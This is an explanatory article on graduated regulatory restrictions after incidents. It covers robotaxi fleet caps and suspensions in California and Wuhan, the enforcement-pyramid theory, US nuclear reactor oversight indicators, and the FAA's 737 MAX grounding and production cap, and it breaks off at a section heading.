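# Graduated restrictions on AI and autonomous systems after incidents

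## What lies between a warning and a ban

On August 18, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to halve its fleet. The day before, one of Cruise's driverless taxis had collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, injuring the taxi's passenger. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the DMV had finished its investigation and the company had taken corrective action, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

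A graduated restriction is a limit on operating a deployed system that is stronger than a warning and weaker than a full ban, and that a regulator can tighten or ease as it learns more. Most of the evidence on how these restrictions work comes from robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and are the AI systems that regulators have most visibly restricted in this way. Around 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions every year, and automated vehicles could reduce collisions significantly, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. If that is right, a ban would lead to deaths that the vehicles could have prevented, but so would leaving a fleet with a dangerous fault on the road. Regulators have reason to want an intermediate option because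 they seldom know in the week after a crash which of these situations they face.

### The forms a restriction takes

The expected number of incidents in a fleet is the number of cars, times the miles each car drives, times the incidents per mile. The first two factors give the total miles driven, or exposure. A fleet cap, which limits how many vehicles may operate at once, reduces only exposure. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 400 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, with one serious incident per million miles, would average one such incident every 25 days. Cutting the fleet to 200 would lengthen the average to 50 days, but each remaining car would be as dangerous per mile as before. The gain would also shrink if the operator drove those cars more miles a day, which a cap on vehicles does not prevent.

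A cap on fleet size limits how many cars a single fault can stop at once, a risk that a rate per mile does not show. On March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan after losing contact with their cloud platform, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Other drivers ran into some of the stalled cars, and one passenger sat on an elevated road for almost two hours.

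More selective limits restrict the operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which an automated system may operate. Shorter hours can keep cars out of rush-hour traffic or darkness without changing how they operate at other times. A ban on one type of road removes the hazards of that road, though it pushes some trips onto other streets. California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because of a series of incursions into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Most freeway miles have no work zone, so the ban covered many roads where the fault would not arise, and it did not address work zones on city streets. A reduced domain can also be a step toward restoring service. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August 2026 only in outlying districts, away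 from the crowded center, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Putting a human back on board changes the risk per mile, provided the person stays alert enough to take over. It helps most with immobilizations, when a driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and cannot continue until a person retrieves or drives it. With someone already inside, the wait is short. The operator has to pay the wage it had hoped to save, so the measure hurts it commercially even if no car is withdrawn from service.

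A freeze on growth keeps the existing risk from increasing but does not reduce it. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after the Wuhan stoppage. Momenta, a different developer from the one involved in Wuhan, obtained a test licence in Shenzhen once the freeze had eased, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). An industry-wide freeze allows time for an investigation, but some of the burden falls on companies that had no part in the incident.

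Suspension and revocation are the most severe restrictions. Suspension takes away a permit temporarily, while revocation ends it, so the operator must apply again or win reinstatement. Both stop the public's exposure to the system, but they don't fix its faults, and passengers return to cars with human drivers, who also crash. Even officials confuse the two terms. The California State Assembly wrote that the DMV "revoked" Cruise's permit in October 2023, although the DMV had announced a suspension.

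### Trigger, size, duration and exit

Every restriction needs a trigger, which can be an event, a number or a finding. American bank law relies on numbers. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a deposit insurance statute that specifies which action the regulator should take when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. The bank can anticipate the action, and the regulator has little room to ignore the problem. But a numerical trigger works only if someone can measure the quantity reliably and it changes before the harm occurs. A finding, such as "unreasonable risk to public safety", covers events that nobody foresaw, but it leads to argument over whether the facts support it.

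The size of a cut is hard to justify, because choosing between 30% and 50% requires an estimate of the risk per mile and a view of how much harm is tolerable while the investigation runs. A regulator that cuts by half without these is following a convention.

A restriction can last until a set date or until the operator meets an exit condition, meaning whatever it must show before the regulator lifts the restriction. "There is no set time for a suspension," according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), so when the suspension ends depends entirely on the exit condition. Cruise's condition for getting its full fleet back had been "appropriate corrective actions", which the company and the regulator could interpret differently. California's current rule calls for data from the company on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Wuhan made less public. A city transport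 official promised in April to publish the findings of the investigation, but when the cars came back Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, FintecDaily reported. Outsiders can't tell whether the company met a condition or enough time had simply passed.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite regard appeal to independent courts as essential wherever officials can choose to move a firm from one sanction to another. They also want the law to set the maximum sanction and specify which offenses can lead to it. These safeguards do not cover restrictions that an operator adopts voluntarily, often at a regulator's request. Hull (2023) reported the halving of Cruise's fleet as an order, but the DMV said it had "requested" the cut. When a regulator only makes a request, neither the company nor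 a neighbor who thinks the step is too weak has a decision to appeal.

### Who can impose one

A permit authority decides whether, where and on what terms a company may operate in its territory. A product-safety authority looks for defects in the vehicle, wherever it drives, and can order a recall, a formal remedy that for software is often a remote update. The two kinds of authority responded differently in October 2021, when a test car of the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The permit authority, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quickly took away the company's permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal product-safety authority, traced the crash to small rounding errors, according to the California State Assembly. A diagnostic function could wrongly flag a harmless discrepancy as an error in the car's location,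 and the automated driving system then shut down, less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. The recall covered three vehicles, and the agency accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy. The DMV did not return the permit until late 2022, and it required a safety driver.

The federal agency had to decide whether a particular defect had been fixed, while the state had to decide whether to let this company run cars there again, which depended only partly on the code fix. A recall covers every affected vehicle in the country but doesn't limit how many may operate or at what hours. A permit condition can set those limits, but only within the state.

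California also divides the power to grant permits. The DMV and the state's Public Utilities Commission have overlapping jurisdiction, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), and San Francisco could only ask the commission to require more safety before approving expansion. The commission cleared Cruise for round-the-clock commercial service days before the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Baldwin and Black call this kind of problem regulatory "white noise", in which a company that hears different demands from different agencies has less reason to respond to any of them.

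Courts can bind both the regulator and the company, but only after someone brings a case. The operator can act fastest and most widely. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo responded to California's order by pausing robotaxi rides on freeways across the United States. However, a company can generally lift a voluntary restriction without asking permission.

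### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement to settle a long dispute between people who thought that companies obey only under threat and people who trusted persuasion. At the base, where most enforcement takes place, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence or shuts the plant, and at the tip it revokes the licence permanently. The regulator moves up and down the pyramid by tit-for-tat, a rule taken from game theory through the work of the political scientist John Scholz. It cooperates first, punishes when the firm cheats, and returns to cooperation once the firm does.

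On this theory, a regulator is in a weak position if its only effective power is to withdraw a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of putting a television station off the air, a penalty so drastic that it is politically possible only for extraordinary offenses. They picture five offenses of rising seriousness and a law with just two penalties, suited to the third and fourth. The two least serious offenses go unpunished because either penalty would look excessive, the most serious is punished too lightly, and firms can work this out. Similarly, where the penalty for rape is death, juries that think it excessive will not convict.

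Intermediate restrictions depend in turn on the threat of a ban. A firm that can negotiate its way into compliance later has good reason not to comply now, since delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. It loses that incentive only if each refusal leads to a harsher restriction. In August 2023, the DMV accepted Cruise's voluntary halving of its fleet but reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits, Carscoops reported.

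The 1992 diagram does not include limits on fleets, hours or roads. A fine deters by changing what the company wants to do in the future. A fleet cap also deters, because it reduces the company's revenue, but it takes cars off the road immediately as well. In the book's terms, it combines deterrence with partial incapacitation. In the original pyramid, only suspension and revocation incapacitate.

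Despite the theory's fame, it is uncertain how well it describes real regulators. Braithwaite and a colleague sorted 96 Australian agencies by their enforcement habits and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. California fits the prediction about drastic sanctions. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke permits, and it had acted against just two manufacturers, though that might equally mean that few companies deserved it. Nielsen and Parker observed in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. Braithwaite's online summary of his work, *Responsive regulation*, lists later studies that he counts as evidence of the theory's effectiveness.

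### Capture, delay and catastrophe

A regulator that spends years bargaining with the same few companies may come to see things their way. Escalation makes this worse in one respect, because the regulator responds more to the firm's attitude than to the damage. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that a cooperative firm can cause widespread harm and be treated mildly, while an awkward one is punished heavily for something minor. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, also warns of favoritism and inconsistency where officials lack the guidance and training to use so much discretion evenly.

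Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal part in enforcement. Braithwaite saw the need for it as a part-time member of Australia's Trade Practices Commission. In the 1980s its chairman, a former director of the country's largest tobacco company, negotiated an advertisement with the industry's lobby to correct a misleading one about passive smoking. According to Braithwaite (2015), in *Responsive Excellence*, the new text still made false claims about safety. A federation of consumer groups challenged the deal in court and won, obtaining the first judicial finding anywhere that passive smoking endangers health. The case supports tripartism but also shows how fragile it is, since defeat would have bankrupted the federation. Critics add that such groups may not represent the public, or may turn into shadow regulators and cause gridlock.

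Delay has done the theory more damage in practice. According to the legal magazine LSJ, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had drawn on the pyramid for its enforcement before a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne examined misconduct in the banks. Money Management's *Regulators failed to stop misconduct* quotes Hayne's interim report of September 2018, which found that when misconduct came to light, "little happened beyond apology from the entity", a slow remediation program and protracted negotiation. In its submission on that report, ASIC conceded that it should use the upper part of the pyramid more often with larger institutions, and in October 2018 it adopted the question "Why not litigate?" as its approach.

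One defense of the pyramid is that ASIC had applied it badly. The Governance Institute argues that the pyramid itself calls for the highest response to serious breaches, particularly by large entities, and that this was missing. But in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) holds that the presumption in favor of dialogue applies however serious the lawbreaking, so serious cases are not assigned to the top in advance. The defense therefore changes the pyramid, and the change seems right for machines on public roads, where other people bear the risk for as long as the talks last.

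Graduated escalation is least suited to rare catastrophic harm. Baldwin and Black argue that where the risk is potentially catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels. Three years earlier, Braithwaite had argued that it is better to begin with dialogue even when a nuclear plant flouts its safety duties, unless there are compelling reasons not to, and that an operator without the competence to run the plant must lose its licence. His exception for compelling reasons narrows the disagreement considerably. Escalation also needs a series of small failures to respond to, and a system that works until it fails disastrously doesn't provide one. Robotaxis mostly do, because their incidents are frequent and usually limited in scale, although simultaneous failures like the one in Wuhan are an exception.

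A regulator can act immediately without imposing a full ban. In California, the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit without prior notice if it finds an "imminent hazard." In November 2026, it used this emergency power to bar Waymo from freeways while still allowing it on city streets.

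## Before driverless cars: numerical triggers at nuclear plants and production limits on aircraft

American regulators have used numerical triggers for nuclear power longer than for any AI system. On April 1, 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, began its Reactor Oversight Process. Every quarter the NRC places each reactor in one of five columns, based on figures the plant reports and problems inspectors find. The column largely determines what the NRC does next.

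The grading system it replaced had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations. It rated a reactor only about once every two years. A poor rating could put the reactor on a Watch List, but this led to little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC.

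### From a count of shutdowns to a color

The NRC color-codes inspection findings by safety significance: Green is very low, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high (Gavrilas, 2025, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*). Performance indicators, which are the plant's own figures, use the same colors, and the NRC intends each threshold to mean something similar for both.

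One of the simplest indicators counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of a running reactor. A scram is a safe response to a disturbance, but each one also relies on the equipment that has to cool the reactor afterward. The plant adjusts the count for the number of critical hours, meaning hours in which the reactor sustained a chain reaction:

scrams per 7,000 critical hours = 7,000 × (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in the same quarters)

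Seven thousand hours is about 80% of a year, so the result is roughly the number of scrams in a year of normal operation. The indicator is White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25.

For example, a reactor with 8,000 critical hours and three scrams scores 2.6, which is Green. A fourth scram raises the score to 3.5, which is White, and a seventh raises it to 6.1, which is Yellow. The reactor would need 29 scrams to reach Red, more than one every two weeks. A reactor that ran for only 6,000 hours would turn White at its third scram, because the same number of scrams over fewer hours is a higher rate.

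The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the two methods the agency used to choose its thresholds. For the boundary between Green and White, the staff took the worst value each plant had recorded and picked a round number that left about 95% of plants in Green. They rejected the mean plus two standard deviations because a few very poor plants would have raised that figure and made the test more lenient.

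The higher boundaries come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often the safety systems would fail to stop each one, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core. The staff used 25 such plant models to see how the estimated frequency of core damage changed as an indicator got worse. Yellow begins where the frequency has risen by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and Red where it has risen by 1 in 10,000. If the frequency rose by the smaller amount at all of the roughly 100 American reactors, there would be, on average, one additional core-damage accident every thousand years.

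Chance still affects the result. Suppose scrams occur independently and each reactor runs for exactly 7,000 hours a year. Among 100 reactors that average one scram a year, about two would have four or more in a typical year by chance, and so turn White. A reactor whose true average has tripled to three would turn White in only about 35% of years. A White indicator is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but it is only weak evidence that the plant has become dangerous.

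A count can also distort the behavior it measures. If manual shutdowns count against the plant, operators have a reason to hesitate before shutting down a reactor in trouble. The NRC tested a revised version of the scram indicator in a six-month pilot and reported on it in a regulatory summary, NRC (2002).

### What each color sets in motion

The Action Matrix is the table that converts colors into a response. The NRC changed some of its entry rules in 2026.

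| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results only | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | White results (before 2026, at most two in one performance area) | Adds a supplemental inspection |
| 3 | One Yellow (before 2026, also three White in one performance area) | Adds a more demanding inspection, which also examines safety culture |
| 4 | Several Yellow or one Red | Adds the most extensive inspection, with attention from headquarters |
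| 5 | A judgment that overall performance is unacceptable | Orders the plant to stay shut |

A single White result is enough to start the process. The second reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, entered Column 2 because of one White indicator in the second quarter of 2016, and a supplemental inspection followed, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*. Scrams drop out of the calculation after four quarters, which can return the indicator to Green. If that happens before the NRC has satisfactorily completed its supplemental inspection, the agency can open a parallel finding that keeps the reactor in its column.

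A plant with seven scrams gets the same color whether its managers are friendly or hostile, whereas escalation in the enforcement pyramid depends on how cooperative a firm is. The staff can depart from the matrix, but they have to treat this as a formal deviation.

Most of these triggers lead to more inspection while the reactor keeps running at full power. Even a Red scram indicator moves a plant to Column 4 without automatically shutting it down. The NRC set its thresholds well short of unsafe operation to leave time to correct a decline, and it holds that some safety margin remains even at Red. The NRC's early *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary* describes responses ranging from management meetings to shutdown orders, but a shutdown order depends on a judgment that has no numerical threshold.

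Separately, the technical specifications in each plant's licence set numerical limits on, for example, how much reactor coolant leaks and how radioactive the coolant is. A plant that exceeds one of these limits must shut down within a short time. The NRC saw no need for a Red threshold on those two indicators because the reactor would already have been shut down under the licence. Such a limit is closer to an automatic restriction on a robotaxi fleet than anything in the first four columns, because it stops the operation without waiting for officials to decide.

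### Whether the indicators gave warning

The process faced its hardest test less than two years after it began, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid from leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years without any warning from the indicators. One of them measured coolant leakage, but this leak was too small to cross its threshold. The NRC assigned a Red finding afterward and did not allow the plant to restart until March 2004.

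Before 2000, NRC staff compared the agency's indicators with its existing opinions of 17 reactors. They found that the indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but were less effective for plants near the average. The agency had rated Davis-Besse average. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no valid indicator measured. The technical basis document accepts that a few serious events will occur with little or no sign of decline beforehand, and it relies on inspection to cover what the indicators omit. That is a fair defense of the indicators but not of the whole process, because inspectors also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

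Later data suggest that the process often detects serious problems late. Gavrilas reports a staff review of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% became evident on their own, for instance through an equipment failure, or came from reactive inspections, follow-up of event reports or the resident inspectors' annual samples. The remaining 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

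There is better evidence for a less mechanical measure, the cross-cutting theme. Inspectors also record whether a finding arose from a wider weakness, such as poor human performance or a failure to identify and fix problems, and the NRC identifies a theme when enough findings share a weakness. A 2020 review, which Gavrilas summarizes, found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor, an event or fault that could have started a path to core damage, within the next year. This association does not show that the weakness caused the decline, but themes could still be useful to a regulator as an early warning.

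The NRC had nonetheless made the test less sensitive in 2015 by raising the number of findings needed for a theme from four to six. Plants crossed the new thresholds 18 times in the following decade. The old criteria would have produced 89 crossings and flagged more plants early, but half of those themes would have lasted for only one assessment period.

Detection is also of limited use if plants recover slowly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) reviewed the new process's first decade and found that nearly 20% of operating reactors had spent at least 40% of that time in what the group called the NRC's penalty box. It concluded that neither the new process nor its predecessor was effective. The group's later article is more favorable about the design because each column requires the NRC to act, which the Watch List did not.

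### Fewer alarms and fewer inspections

By 2025 the indicators rarely left Green. King finds that 86% fewer indicators were above Green in an average year from 2015 to 2024 than in the previous 15 years. Accident precursors have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and annual scrams since 2020 are roughly half what they were in the first five years, despite a slight rise toward the end. King attributes the improvement partly to changes in plant equipment and better maintenance. Because precursors also fell, the trend is probably not just a result of better scorekeeping. But a Green result is now less informative than it was, because nearly all plants have improved and a threshold that 95% of them could meet in the 1990s now distinguishes very few.

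The NRC's staff took the improvement as grounds for lighter oversight, which a 2024 statute and a May 2025 executive order had called for. On January 26, 2026, the Commission decided that several White results would no longer together put a plant in Column 3 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A White finding that the plant's operator identifies would no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors would still check the repair. The NRC's staff hoped this would encourage operators to look for faults themselves.

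All sides accepted that no reactor had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015, but they disagreed about whether to drop the rule that adds those results up. Gavrilas argued that dropping it would therefore change little. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, concluded from the same fact that the program might be working as intended and needed no change. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, called the decision premature, since the exemption for self-identified findings would already reduce the number of White results. The record can't settle the dispute, because plants may have avoided a third White result because of its consequences. The staff conceded that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 longer than it should.

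On March 25, 2026, the Commission went further and approved a smaller inspection program. Together with earlier and proposed changes, it cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The program drops the separate procedure for checking the plants' indicator data, and inspectors do some of that work under other procedures. King justified this by saying the checks had found few errors, and very few that moved a reactor to another column. The staff had also planned to replace all the indicators, but dropped the plan after the industry pointed out that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed.

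These decisions make the process depend more on self-reported numbers and reduce the independent checks on them. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each site, which limits the risk. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the cumulative effect of its reforms on safety. Serious events are so rare that it could take many years of data to tell whether the cuts did harm.

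### The 737 MAX: a grounding, then a monthly limit

In aviation, by contrast, an accident can trigger a numerical limit. But regulators first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX completely. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automated flight-control function relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after China and many other countries had done so.

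The grounding lasted 20 months, and the conditions for lifting it addressed the fault directly. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once per event and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the changes, test the sensors, make a check flight with each stored aircraft and give pilots new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA relied on engineering analysis and test flights. It did not require a period of safe service by the modified aircraft, which would have been impossible while the fleet was grounded.

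In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Shepardson and Catchpole report that four key bolts were missing. The FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with similar panels for less than three weeks, until it approved an inspection method. The inspections dealt with the panels, but the missing bolts also raised doubts about Boeing's other factory work, so the agency stepped up its oversight of the factories and capped production of all MAX models at 38 a month, according to FLYING's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*.

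A production cap affects only aircraft that haven't been built yet. Unlike a cap on a robotaxi fleet, it may lower the risk from each aircraft as well as the number built, because a factory that speeds up before its suppliers and new workers are ready has to finish jobs out of order, which makes mistakes more likely. The cap also costs the company money, since plane makers receive most of the price on delivery. It had little direct effect for much of 2024, though, because Boeing was building fewer than 38 aircraft a month, partly due to a strike.

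The figure of 38 was close to the rate Boeing had been working toward before the accident. It was a freeze at a convenient level and did not come from an estimate of how many defects each additional aircraft would bring. To judge when to go faster, Boeing adopted six measures in a quality plan that the FAA had demanded:

- the share of employees rated proficient
- hours spent correcting faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants
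- shortages of parts
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory
- quality defects found before delivery

These measures concern the process that failed and change much sooner than accident rates would. But the FAA did not publicly commit to the values at which it would raise Boeing's production limit, so outsiders cannot check its decisions the way they can recompute a nuclear plant's scram indicator.

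The first increase took 21 months. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. In May 2026 the agency supported a rise to 47. AviationPros reports that Boeing had tested its production system at that rate before the final review began. Each increase was between 10% and 12%, small enough for the agency to examine the factory at one rate before considering the next.

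News reports differ on whether the cap still exists. Yamat and Funk describe the October 2025 decision as raising the limit, while Air Data News writes that the FAA lifted the cap. Boeing still needs the FAA's approval to raise its production rate. Its next target is 52 a month, but slow wing production has delayed a stable rate of 47, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. By late November 2026 the FAA had added a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from that line and speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

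### What the nuclear numbers required

The NRC oversees about 100 reactors, few enough to station inspectors at every site and study individual plants in detail. So few reactors have almost no accidents from which to calculate a rate. The last core-damage accident at an American commercial reactor was at Three Mile Island in 1979. The agency could still use numerical triggers because engineers broadly agreed that the outcome to prevent was core damage, and agreed on the sequences of failures that lead to it. That let them estimate how much scrams, which are frequent and fairly harmless, changed the chance of core damage.

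Reactors also had long operating records before the NRC set its thresholds, and their basic design changed slowly enough for old data to remain useful. The agency could therefore base its thresholds on ordinary performance. A company that replaces its driving software every few weeks gives a regulator a much less stable baseline. California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles contain no numerical thresholds for restrictions.

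Reporting the indicators is formally voluntary. Plants follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the industry body produced jointly with the NRC. But a plant could hardly conceal a scram, because it has a separate legal duty to report one within hours and an inspector works on the site.

Even with these advantages, the NRC could not calculate a risk figure for everything it measured. Unplanned changes in power had correlated well with plant performance in the past, but the staff could not link them directly to the probability of core damage, so they set a White threshold for that indicator but no Yellow or Red threshold.

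## 2012 to 2022: permits that could be kept or withdrawn, with little in between

California wrote its first rules for autonomous vehicles with almost no operating record, whereas the NRC had decades of reactor data when it chose its thresholds. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) expressly allowed companies to test the vehicles on public roads and left most of the detail to the DMV. The rules that followed let companies advance in small steps, but until 2026 the DMV could formally respond to a failure only by suspending or revoking a permit.

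### Small steps on the way up

The statute required a company to have $5 million of insurance, or an equivalent bond or proof of self-insurance, and to have a driver at the wheel during tests. Many of the requirements for vehicles in ordinary use concerned equipment. An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature (2012) lists a control within easy reach of the operator for turning the automation off and a cabin indicator showing when it was on.

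The statute also authorized the DMV to make rules about the total number of autonomous vehicles deployed, so the department had some legal basis for capping fleets from the start. The regulations it wrote did not include a middle step between keeping and withdrawing a permit.

Its first regulations, in 2014, covered testing with a driver. A company paid $150 to register 10 vehicles and 20 drivers under a one-year renewable permit, Autoblog (2014) reported. The second set, which took effect at the start of April 2018, covered cars with nobody at the wheel. It created one permit for driverless testing and another for deployment, meaning use by the public. Only a deployment permit allowed a company to charge passengers. Companies had to define their operational design domain, keep a communication link to each car and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

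Companies could apply for the permits in any order, though they typically began with safety drivers, according to *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety*, a University of California white paper. To apply, a company filled out a simple form attesting to its own readiness and attached evidence. It had to apply again if it wanted to change the operational design domain.

The California DMV also saw little of the evidence from earlier stages. Companies had to test under controlled conditions before going onto public roads but did not have to submit the results, so the department could not analyze them, as it acknowledged in its 2019 *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also gained experience slowly, receiving three applications for driverless testing and issuing one permit in the first 16 months of the driverless rules.

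Permits could be very narrow. The California DMV allowed the developer AutoX to test a single driverless car on specified streets in San Jose with speed limits of up to 45 mph, in fair weather or light precipitation. Pony.ai's permit of May 2021 covered six cars on specified streets in three cities, between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., according to socalTECH's *Robotaxi Company Pony.ai Gets Permits To Test Vehicles In Irvine* (2021). A regulator might tighten such limits on numbers, hours, roads and weather after an incident, but the 2018 rules gave the DMV no power to, for example, cut Pony.ai's six cars to three or end its daily testing at noon.

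Testing with and without a driver required separate permits, which gave the DMV one intermediate option. It could suspend a company's driverless permit and let the company keep testing with a person at the wheel.

### Uber in Arizona

A state's permit rules also constrain a company only if it wants to operate in that state. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person monitored each car. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no special permit for such tests.

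On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot restrict anyone's operations, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency maneuvers. The safety driver, who might still have braked, had been looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of these cars from two people to one.

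Uber stopped its road tests in every city the day after the crash. On March 26, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in the state, with no end date and no published conditions for lifting the suspension. Other companies could continue testing there. Uber closed its Arizona test operation in May. In California, it let its permit expire at the end of March, and the DMV told the company that any new application would have to address the investigations into the crash.

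Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh that December, with Pennsylvania's authorization. It increased the crew to two employees in the front of each car and ran the cars on a loop of about a mile between company offices, in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 25 mph. It also kept the Volvo's own automatic braking active, which it had previously disabled when its software was driving. Uber designed these restrictions itself. Arizona had suspended the company's tests without working out comparable restrictions, and the safety board later criticized the state for insufficient oversight.

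The case also weakens the assumption that a human on board is a safe fallback, because Herzberg died in a test that had one. A second employee can watch the road while the first handles other tasks, and can notice when the first stops paying attention, so crew size and supervision matter as much as requiring someone to be on board.

### Pony.ai lost two permits for different reasons

After Pony.ai's crash in Fremont on October 28, 2021, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permit. Several later accounts conflate this suspension with a separate action against the company's safety-driver permit, or give the wrong month.

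| Date | Permit | What the DMV did |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2021 | Testing without a driver | Suspended it, effective immediately |
| May 24, 2022 | Testing with a safety driver | Revoked it |
| Late 2022 | Testing with a safety driver | Reinstated it |

The November date comes from a DMV statement quoted in Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). A news report in the AI Incident Database dates the suspension to December, when the press covered it. The California State Assembly describes the first action as a revocation and lists a reinstatement both before and after the second action. That order is hard to reconcile with reports from the time. Pony.ai kept its safety-driver permit through the first suspension but later lost it, and still did not have it on September 23, 2022, according to AZPM's *Self-driving car startup that lost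 permit in California coming to Tucson* (2022).

Pony.ai corrected the rounding error in its code on the evening of the crash and updated every affected vehicle the next day, three weeks before the DMV's suspension, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Only in February 2022 did NHTSA tell the company that it considered the software defective and ask for a formal report. The resulting recall was the first of an automated driving system. No car still ran the old code, but the recall put the defect on the public record.

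A suspension can still make sense after a repair, since a regulator could reasonably ask whether other diagnostic checks might also shut the system down. But Claims Journal reported that it was unclear at the time which aspect of the crash had prompted the DMV to act, so other developers could not tell what to avoid.

The DMV revoked the permit because of the safety drivers' records, not the software. The 2018 rules required test drivers to have no more than one penalty point on their licences and no drunk-driving offense in the past ten years. UPI (2022) reported that a DMV spokesperson told TechCrunch the agency had found numerous violations on the records of active safety drivers while reviewing Pony.ai's application to renew its permit. The company answered that it had driven 6.8 million test miles since 2017 without a reported injury, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai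 permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022). That reply didn't address the DMV's concern, since safety drivers are there in case the software fails. A regulator with more options could have barred the drivers with bad records, or halted testing until the company had checked all of them, without ending the permit.

Pony.ai then turned to Arizona, as Uber had. By September it planned to test in Tucson with safety drivers trained in partnership with a local college.

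### Cruise's night service

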